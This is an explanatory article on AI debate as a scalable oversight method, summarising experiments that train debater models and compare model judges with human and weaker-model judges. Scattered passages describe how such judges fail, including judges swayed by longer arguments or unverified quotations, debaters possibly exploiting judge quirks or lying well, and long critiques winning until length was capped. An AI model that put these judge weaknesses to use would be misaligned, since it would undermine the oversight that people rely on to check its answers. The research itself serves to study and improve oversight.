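The debaters were Llama 3 8B models first trained to imitate existing debate speeches. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Each version's score, r, was the average final probability the judge gave that side. The researchers then used a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the better one.

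Standard DPO records only which version won. The modified form also accounts for the margin by setting the model's target preference for the first version to 1/(1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the two versions' scores. If the versions score 0.7 and 0.5, the target is 0.80. If they score 0.70 and 0.69, it is 0.52, so the model learns very little from a narrow win. This is useful only if the judge's probabilities are meaningful. In a preliminary comparison, a debater trained this way won 58% of its debates against one trained with log-odds, the kind of reward Anthropic had used.

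Training raised the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. When a debater argued against an equal copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one trained only to imitate (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge had not trained on these debaters' speeches, and the debaters' reward did not depend on which answer was correct. Training the debater to win before this judge therefore also made the transcripts more useful for finding the truth.

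Consultancy training taught the consultant to persuade the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

Refutation, which Irving and colleagues saw as the main strength of debate, seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies. When it read two opposing consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's speech, it was right 75% of the time. It was also just as accurate on debates with a single speech per side, where neither side could reply. Most of debate's advantage here came from the judge seeing evidence for both answers. Trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as much of the story as untrained ones.

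The researchers also checked whether the debaters had merely learned the quirks of one judge by having GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge, evaluate their speeches. Debaters that did well with the fine-tuned judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. The debaters' result suggests that their skill was not specific to the fine-tuned judge, but it is weaker evidence about how they would do with human judges, because both models are from OpenAI and may share preferences that people don't have.

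### Writing instructions instead

A prompted judge needs no training data. Kenton and colleagues prompt the judge to decide only whether the proposer's original final answer is correct, to ignore persuasive language, and to think step by step before naming a winner. They also warn it that the critic has instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. This was false in three of the four main debate runs, where the critic was instructed to confirm a correct solution. The warning still described well how the critic came to behave, because the critic's reward depended on the proposer losing.

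Some judging criteria can lead to wrong verdicts. This judge must reject a solution that relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, so a proposer with the right answer can lose. The rule guards against invented theorems, since the judge cannot look theorems up. A model also doesn't always follow its instructions. The prompt instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language, but long critiques won so often in early runs that the researchers had to limit their length.

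A prompt can also divide the verdict into separate criteria. In *Debatrix* (2024), a system for judging debates between people, a model assesses each side on several dimensions, including sources and language, and then combines the results. On debates from DebateArt, a website whose users vote on the winner, the researchers counted a difference of up to three points on sources or language as a tie, because they had noticed that human voters tend to overlook small differences there. This also fits the judge to human verdicts, but the researchers did it by hand and adjusted only one number.

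Persona prompts are meant to reproduce the verdicts of a particular kind of person. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and also tested model judges prompted with specific demographic profiles and beliefs. Carro and colleagues gave some model judges a false belief about a technology, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed, and gave others the true belief. In most settings, debate helped the model judges less than it did people.

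A model given the persona of a mistaken person may imitate that person poorly. People usually have reasons for a false belief and may give it up when a debater rebuts those reasons. A model that has only an instruction to hold the belief may keep it whatever the debaters write, or drop it immediately because it learned the correct answer in training.

Prompting also requires human data, because without some human verdicts a developer cannot tell whether a prompted judge agrees with people. In his talk, Michael said that models were not yet very good at judging or debating, and that he expected debate to need as much investment in human feedback as RLHF receives.

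### How many judges have learned from human verdicts?

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, wrote that the company was looking into training its model judges to be better proxies for human judges. Its experiments with prompted judges had been disappointing. Debate did much worse than showing the judge the text hidden from it, and when there was no hidden text, debate did not help weak judges at all. The arguments seemed quite good, so the team suspected that the models were bad at judging. It planned to improve the judges first, then train the debaters and see whether the results got better.

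The second part of the plan has since appeared, but the first has not. Shah and Farquhar reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the company's work on this kind of oversight went into debate experiments that it had not yet published. In August, Kenton and colleagues published a paper in which they trained the debaters but only prompted the judge. In a side experiment, they trained a critic to act as the judge and classify solutions as correct or incorrect, using labels from the answer key rather than from people. It learned to do this reasonably well.

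Kenton and colleagues list three other experiments that trained language models to debate. Only one of the four had a judge that learned from human verdicts:

| Experiment | What the judge learned from | During debater training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (2023) | Correct answers | Judge keeps learning |
| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | Human verdicts and confidence | Judge stays fixed |
| Wells and colleagues (2026) | Nothing beyond its prompt | Judge stays fixed |
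| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Nothing beyond its prompt | Judge stays fixed |

The evidence for the 2018 plan to train a judge on human verdicts therefore comes from a single experiment on questions about short stories. The two experiments from 2026 used stronger models and harder optimisation, but their debaters trained against prompted general-purpose models. A judge trained on human verdicts might resist the tricks that worked on those models, or it might have its own weaknesses. Debaters that become more accurate under a prompted judge might not do so under a human one.

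## Comparing model judges with human judges

Suppose a model judge and a human judge are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they never make a mistake on the same question, they agree on 60% of the questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. They agree on every question only if they make exactly the same mistakes. Equal accuracy therefore does not show that the model imitates the person, and researchers have to compare their verdicts case by case to find out.

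### What to measure

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the model and the person give the same verdict. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. If each of them sides with the proposer in 90% of debates, they will agree on 82% even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge picks each side. In this example A and C are both 0.82, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

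Correlation can make a model judge seem closer to people than it is. A model that is always harsher than people can still have scores that correlate highly with theirs, even though it can give different verdicts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 model judges with human raters. The scores of 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those models also passed a test based on kappa, which compared their agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

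Kappa can't tell imitation from two judges who are both often right. The pair with independent errors has a kappa of 0.36 if both answers are equally common, although neither copies the other. Questions with known answers help here. If the two judges have accuracies a and b, the share of questions that both get wrong is:

W = (A + 1 − a − b) / 2

If W is larger than (1 − a)(1 − b), the model and the human judge share more errors than chance would produce. The cases the person got wrong are the most informative, because a perfect imitator repeats all of those mistakes, while an independent judge with 80% accuracy repeats only 20% of them.

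A model judge may make the same errors as human judges without imitating how they judge. For example, a transcript may mislead both if the debater with the right answer never quotes the decisive passage. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the usual formula for correlated votes, ten such judges provide as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. The errors of the most accurate models were more strongly correlated, even between models from different companies. A developer who checks one model's verdicts against another's therefore gets less evidence from their agreement than if their errors were independent, and no direct evidence of how people would judge.

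Training also depends on whether a model judge responds to changes in an argument the way people do. Suppose a debater rewrites a speech, and its chance of winning with human judges rises from 0.60 to 0.70. A model whose score rises from 0.80 to 0.90 overestimates the chance of winning both times, but it still rewards the rewrite. Another model might give the original speech 0.60, matching the human judges, and the new one 0.50. A comparison using only the original speech would show perfect agreement, but training with this model would discourage a rewrite that works better with people.

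All of these measures need a human benchmark, because people disagree too. A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If 70 out of 100 people would side with the proposer on every transcript, two people picked at random would agree only 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority verdict would agree with a random person 70% of the time.

*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared 23 models with human judges on a benchmark of 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 people. It calculated the average agreement (kappa) between pairs of human raters, then replaced one rater with a model and calculated it again. Several models agreed with the human raters about as well as another person did, and one version of Qwen, an open-weight model, agreed with them more. Larger models generally agreed more with the average human rating.

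Strong models still gave lower scores than people did and separated good speeches from bad ones more sharply. The lower scores would do little harm in a debate, since a judge who marks both sides down equally picks the same winner. The sharper separation would matter more, because it would give debaters a larger reward for the same improvement. The benchmark also measures how good a speech is, and a good speech can defend a wrong answer.

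### People and GPT-4 under the same rules

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison on whole debates. It used QuALITY questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for three rounds, one for the correct answer and one for the most tempting wrong answer. The debaters used best-of-16 sampling, in which a model that had not seen the story picked each speech from 16 candidates. A program marked which quotations were genuine. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit, so neither had the advantage of more text.

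The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21 of them as judges. They chose these by how well they agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts, without looking at the correct answers. The 21 gave 953 verdicts on 47 test questions. The table compares their accuracy with that of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
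| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People were more accurate than the model in every condition, but debate raised the accuracy of both by 28 percentage points over having only the question. Consultancy, which gives the judge a single adviser, raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by only 6. The model's 76% accuracy with debate comes from 47 questions and has a standard error of about six points, so the equal gains from debate may be partly luck. Debate also beat consultancy when the researchers tested model judges on 400 questions.

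The accuracies don't determine how often the judges agree on individual questions. Judges who are right 88% and 76% of the time on the same questions could agree on anywhere from 64% to 88% of them.

Judging the same transcripts, people were underconfident in debates, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in every condition. Keeping only the human verdicts on debates with at least 75% confidence would have left 65% of the questions, and the judges would have been right on 94% of these. The model was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Model judges also favoured longer arguments, even when these were worse, and sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, against their instructions.

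Khan and colleagues read every transcript on which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In two thirds of the wrong verdicts on debates, the debater with the right answer had used its evidence badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In a quarter, the judge had misread the debate or missed something important. A careful model given the same transcripts might therefore make many of the same errors.

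The study also compared what persuades model and human judges. Twenty debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection and revision, competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. Each received an Elo rating based on its wins and losses, as chess players do. In debates between two copies of the same debater, the judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher rating. But in consultancy, the judge was less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive.

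To see whether this held for people, the researchers showed human judges debates by two weaker debaters, and the judges' accuracy also fell. But they were about equally accurate with both debaters, although model judges had rated one at 79 and the other at −60. That 139-point gap is more than twice the 62-point gap between the better of the two and the best GPT-4-Turbo debater, rated 141. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the judges' accuracy, not from their rankings of the same speeches, and it covers only 32 questions.

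In a small experiment, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 examples from the debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected. The model's accuracy rose when it learned to give only the correct answer, but fell when it learned to reproduce the human judges' written reasoning. The researchers suspect that copying a person's reasoning kept the model from learning to reason well itself. If so, training a judge to match human explanations is a poor way to make it more accurate, though the experiment did not measure whether the model's verdicts became more like those of human judges.

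### GPT-4 as a judge of human debaters

In the main experiments by Michael and colleagues, people filled every role, though GPT-4 was the debater in some other sessions. Most of the human debaters came from New York University's debate team. The human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. These transcripts can be used to test model judges on arguments written by people.

Dan Valentine, who co-wrote the study by Khan and colleagues, later described a test that the paper left out, in which the team gave the transcripts to its GPT-4 judge. He said, without giving figures, that the model was more accurate on debates than on consultancies and agreed with the human judges much more in debates.

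Agreement would have been higher in debates even if the model had shared none of the human errors, because both judges were more accurate there. If GPT-4 was right in 76% of these debates and 54% of these consultancies, as in the team's own experiment, and its errors were independent of the human ones, it would agree with people on about 68% of the debates and 52% of the consultancies. The human judges had also asked questions and commented during the debates, and their comments often revealed which side they favoured, so the team removed the judge's last comment when it used these debates for fine-tuning. Valentine did not say whether the team had done the same here. If not, GPT-4 could have inferred some of the human verdicts from the comments.

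The debaters in these transcripts were trying to persuade a person. Valentine expected that people who knew a model was judging them would try many strange strategies, and said he would not be surprised if some worked well enough that more persuasive debaters no longer made the judge more accurate. He thinks models are much more vulnerable to odd attacks than people are.

### Equal accuracy on claims about COVID-19

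*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports both accuracy and case-by-case agreement. Its 68 human judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, and the judge could ask them questions. The human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

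The researchers then tested model judges with the same procedure. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was right 70.7% of the time. Both were about as accurate as the human judges, but GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict in only 67.9% of cases. If its errors had been independent of the human judges' errors, the agreement rate would have been about 58%.

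If these figures cover the same set of cases, the formula above implies that GPT-4o and the human judges were both wrong in 14% of them. GPT-4o would then have repeated about 47% of the human judges' mistakes. A judge with the same accuracy but independent errors would have repeated 30%, and one that perfectly imitated the human judges would have repeated all of them. The true overlap may be larger, since rerunning an interactive debate can produce a different transcript from the one the person read. It's also unclear how much agreement to expect, because even two people with similar beliefs would not always agree on a claim.

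Other model judges received a persona with the beliefs and demographic profile of one of the human participants. The personas made them more accurate. They were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not, both well above the human judges. But they agreed with the people they were supposed to portray 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a persona. By the same calculation, they repeated only about 30% of the human mistakes.

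The personas may therefore have made the model a more accurate judge, but hardly better at imitating human judges. A developer who wants correct verdicts might welcome the extra eight points, but for one who wants to know how sceptical people would respond to a debate, they are a sign that the persona isn't working. In consultancy, however, personas raised the model's agreement with people from 52.2%, which was no better than chance, to 64.7%.

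### Judges who start with a belief

Carro and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 507 human verdicts and more than 75,000 from models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, the true statement was that the American supercomputer Frontier became the first public machine to perform a billion billion calculations per second, in 2022. The false statement was that it was the first to perform a million billion.

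Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements for three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. Unlike in the experiments with short stories, the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges. Their advantage over the judges was supposed to come from being more capable and knowing more. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

Each participant saw only one debate, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The table shows results for people who judged alone and for models that had no instructions about what to believe. The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons, and those below 0.05 count as statistically significant.

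| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Change in points | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | 0.48 |
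| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | below 0.01 |

Carro and colleagues' conclusion that debate helps people more than it helps weaker models refers to the change in accuracy. After the debate, seven of the eight models were still more accurate than people, and the five commercial ones were ahead by more than 20 points. A developer who needed correct verdicts on these questions would have done better with Claude Sonnet 4, even after debate apparently made it less accurate, than with a person helped by debate.

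The starting points also make the changes hard to compare. People began below 50%, so they had plenty of room to improve, while Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most 7 points. Debate removed 28% of people's initial errors and 37% of GPT-5.2's. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could add little new information. Carro and colleagues suggest this is why their model judges gained less than Khan and colleagues' judges, which had no prior information about the story.

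The changes are also based on few cases. Of the 92 people, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. GPT-5.2 made 13 corrections and 2 new mistakes in 198 verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4 made 5 corrections and 17 new mistakes in 190. Claude's decline was not statistically significant.

The human gain of 16 points may be too high as well. Two other groups also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone. Their accuracy started at 52.0% and 50.5% and rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, respectively. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about 10 points. The group in the table started unusually low, and people who guess again after an unlucky first guess tend to improve even without help.

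Consultancy helped neither people nor Claude Sonnet 4. The accuracy of 80 people went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Claude's accuracy fell significantly, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and its confidence fell slightly.

None of these models had been trained on human verdicts about debates. The results show that a general-purpose model with a prompt can respond to a debate differently from a person, but they provide little evidence about a judge trained to predict people's verdicts, as proposed in the 2018 plan. The paper also compares averages, not verdicts on individual debates, so readers can't tell how often any of the models agreed with the people who had read the same text.

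### Giving a model a mistaken belief

To give the models more room for correction, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic. The table shows each group's accuracy before and after a debate:

| Judge | Mistaken belief | Correct belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People (own beliefs) | 20.0% → 44.4% | 61.7% → 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
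| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 86.4% → 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% → 26.8% | 89.9% → 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% → 7.6% | 99.0% → 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% → 20.2% | 97.0% → 100% |

Across its two groups, each model began at about 50% accuracy, close to human accuracy but for a different reason. People's general beliefs only loosely determined their specific answers, while the models almost always followed the assigned belief. The debates pushed Claude and GPT-5.2 further towards their assigned beliefs. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both groups, with significant overall gains of 7 and 10 points. Among judges with a mistaken belief, people gained more than any model, though their gain was not significant after correction.

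The prompt told these judges to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model could interpret these as conflicting instructions. A judge that kept a mistaken belief may have been unpersuaded by the debate, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned perspective.

When people were at least 75% confident after a debate, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. In panels of Claude judges, confidence depended more on whether an answer fitted the judge's assigned belief than on whether it was correct. Fitting the belief added about 10 points of confidence, while being correct added only 3.5. Selecting the Claude judges' most confident verdicts would therefore favour true answers from judges with a correct belief and false answers from the others.

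The researchers tried stronger methods on the three small open-weight models. One was persona capping, which adjusts a model's internal activations to keep them close to those of a certain character, such as an astronomer or a person afraid of flying. Persona capping produced the intended answer in 58% of cases on its own and in 79% when combined with written beliefs and a demographic persona. Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any small model under any of these methods.

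The order of the arguments explains much of this failure. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. With the same arguments, Llama therefore improved on its initial accuracy of 74.4% in one order and did worse than chance in the other. Claude showed no significant effect of order, so its errors need a different explanation.

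### Panels of judges

Different people make different mistakes, so combining their verdicts can remove some errors. In the study by Khan and colleagues, pooling up to six human verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on the same debate raised accuracy by about 4 points. Combining repeated verdicts from one model can correct random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

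Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but had not talked to each other. A simple majority vote was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the second figure to 65.3%. In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, although their confidence rose by 5 points.

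The model panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and in half of the panels, most judges were assigned the false belief. With three judges, the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, and that of a weighted vote from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither change was significant, and seven judges did not do significantly better than three. The design explains part of this, because when two of three judges are told to hold a false belief and mostly keep to it, the vote will usually be wrong. The human groups had the same balance of general beliefs, but people with a mistaken belief changed their answers more often.

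Discussion could make the model panels less accurate. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority switched away from the right answer. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. Those with the correct answer switched somewhat more often than those with the wrong one, although they had been more confident.

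Panels of seven judges drawn from five models and given different demographic personas did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment does not show whether the mix of models or the mix of personas was responsible, and it did not include voting without discussion in such panels.

The study also placed each human judge in a discussion with two model judges that had opposite beliefs. The humans' accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant. Of the humans who started with a mistaken general belief, 41.7% ended with the right answer, compared with 24.4% of the models assigned a false belief. The models' average confidence stayed above 84 throughout.

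## When a weaker model can judge stronger debaters

If the judge is as capable as the debaters, it might have found the answer without them, so the experiment cannot test whether debate helps people supervise more capable systems. Many experimenters therefore use a judge model weaker than the debaters to imitate the gap between people and a more capable AI.

Using a weaker model to judge stronger debaters is a version of sandwiching, a method in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do about a subject, and experts who know more than the model check the result. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* replaced the non-experts with weaker models and the experts with answer keys, which made the experiments cheaper and faster.

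The set-up may also be realistic. Kenton and colleagues think developers could naturally come to use each generation of models as the judge for training the next. In that case the weaker model would not be a stand-in for a human judge, and the experiment would test the arrangement developers use.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Using a weaker model to represent a person has several weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data. A person overseeing a superhuman system might make quite different mistakes. For example, two models that learned the same misconception from the same web pages may both miss an error that a person would notice, so it will never come up in the debate.

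The gap in ability is also small. The 2024 researchers acknowledge that their debaters were far from superhuman at many tasks, and that people may be unable to follow a superhuman system's arguments. In the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about 66% of the problems alone. The debater initially solved slightly fewer and overtook the judge only after some training. Carro and colleagues chose their debater and judges by their rankings on general benchmarks, and describe the gap as smallest for the commercial judges and largest for people and small open models. Yet the small models did not respond to debate as people did, so a less knowledgeable model does not necessarily respond like a less knowledgeable person.

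A third weakness is that the debaters may be poor at defending a wrong answer, because developers train commercial models to be honest. A weak judge could then look better than it would against a debater that lies well.

### What weak judges could do in 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* was the broadest test of weak judges at the time, with nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In five others, including school mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw the same text as the debaters. The ninth combined questions with images that the judge and debaters could all see.

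Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each debate had three rounds, with one debater assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. This is a low bar, since consultancy represents a worst case. A judge that simply answers the question itself is a harder comparison, since oversight that does worse than this is a waste of effort. The table shows how debate compared with the judge answering alone on the text tasks:

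| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When the judge cannot read the article, debaters can help just by quoting it. Verified quotations give the judge facts it could not otherwise have known, so it needs little skill to benefit. Even so, every judge in the study, including the weakest, was most accurate when it could read the whole article.

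When nothing is hidden from the judge, the debaters can contribute only reasoning, and a judge that cannot solve the problem may not be able to tell a valid step from a plausible false one. More persuasive debaters also made little difference to the judge's accuracy on these tasks, though they clearly improved it when they had an article to quote from.

The researchers found that extra rounds, worked examples for the judge and best-of-4 selection of the speeches had little effect. Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict made no difference or lowered its accuracy. They suspect that a weak judge with its own chain of reasoning relies less on the better reasoning in the debate, and that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates.

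They then looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 84% without checking anything. In consultancy, the judges came close to doing this, and were as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. For training, catching more wrong answers may be worth rejecting more right ones, since a judge that accepts everything will reinforce whatever mistakes the stronger model already makes.

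At the end of 2024, there was good evidence that weak judges could use debaters' quotations from a text the judges had not read, but little that they could use debaters' better reasoning about a problem the judges could already see.

### Five pairs of models on code and logic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to tasks where the judge sees the same information as the debaters, using newer models and harder problems. The code questions were 976 programming-competition problems, where a program is correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The logic questions came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

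A proposer wrote a solution. A copy of the same model, acting as critic, chose whether to agree with the solution. The two exchanged speeches for two rounds, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended the same kind of solution without a critic. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, so this is a fairer comparison than the 2024 consultancy.

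Because the proposers were right in more than half the cases, a judge could score well on accuracy just by agreeing. Elasky and colleagues therefore measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and on wrong answers. For each of these two classes, the F1 score is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of answers the judge rightly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores.

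Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 (140/170) for the correct answers and zero for the wrong ones, because it never rejects an answer, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A second judge accepts 50 of the 70 correct answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is also 70%, but its F1 scores are 0.77 (100/130) and 0.57 (40/70), which gives a macro-F1 of 0.67.

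The next table shows how often each model solved the problems by itself, and the judge's macro-F1 in the two conditions:

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.69 | 0.83 |
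| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points. Elasky and colleagues treat this lower estimate as more reliable. Debate made no significant difference for the other two pairs, and the experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points for them.

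Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, but 92% of its verdicts after a debate were right. The judge in the gpt-oss pair could solve most of its problems and gained nothing from debate. The tasks differ, so these solve rates are not directly comparable, but a judge can evidently benefit from a debate about a problem it can't solve.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pair, wrongly accepted answers fell from 16.0% of all verdicts to 8.7%. About a quarter of the proposer's answers were wrong, so the judge went from accepting roughly 60% of those to accepting a third. As a share of all verdicts, wrongly accepted answers also fell from 18.3% to 8.3% for the Gemini pair and from 27.7% to 18.5% for the Claude pair. Wrong rejections stayed level or fell slightly. The drop in wrong acceptances matters for training because accepting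 a wrong answer rewards bad reasoning, which is worse than withholding a reward from a correct one.

Extra text alone does not explain the gain. On the code problems, replacing the single consultant with two independent ones made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's macro-F1 by nearly 6 points.

One commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, worried that macro-F1 favours debate. Judges agree with the proposer more often in consultancy, and macro-F1 gives lower scores to judges that favour one verdict, even if they are no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers replied that, for the larger Qwen pair, judges who accepted answers at random at the rates seen in each condition would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That difference accounts for about 1 point of the 14-point gain. Plain accuracy also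 rose by 8 to 11 points for the three pairs that gained, so the objection does not change the result.

### What separated the pairs that gained

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong, and the judge must check what the critic writes instead of repeating it.

All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. This advantage did not predict which pairs would gain, because a critic helps only if it is also better than the judge. In the table below, the judge alone sees only the question and the answer; with a critic, it also sees the critic's opening statement. The critics' scores are calculated from the error rates in the paper. The last column shows how often the judge did some checking itself,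 such as tracing the program on an example.

| Debaters / judge | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with critic | Judge checks (alone → with critic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 98% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 94% → 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 67% → 16% |
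| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 61% → 25% |

In the pairs that gained, the critic scored at least 12 points higher than the judge, and the judge with a critic did about as well as the critic alone. In the other two pairs, the critic could add almost nothing, and the judge largely stopped checking once it had a critic's input.

One code problem shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge from the larger Qwen pair re-ran the examples in the problem statement, found that they worked and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge saw the argument that the total for n nodes is at least 2n − 1. It rederived this bound, then tried a new case, three nodes with a total of 3. The smallest possible total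 is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the judge rejected the program.

The judge in the gpt-oss pair missed a similar chance. A program printed the wrong number when its input was zero, and the critic named that input. The judge drew up a table of test cases as if the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

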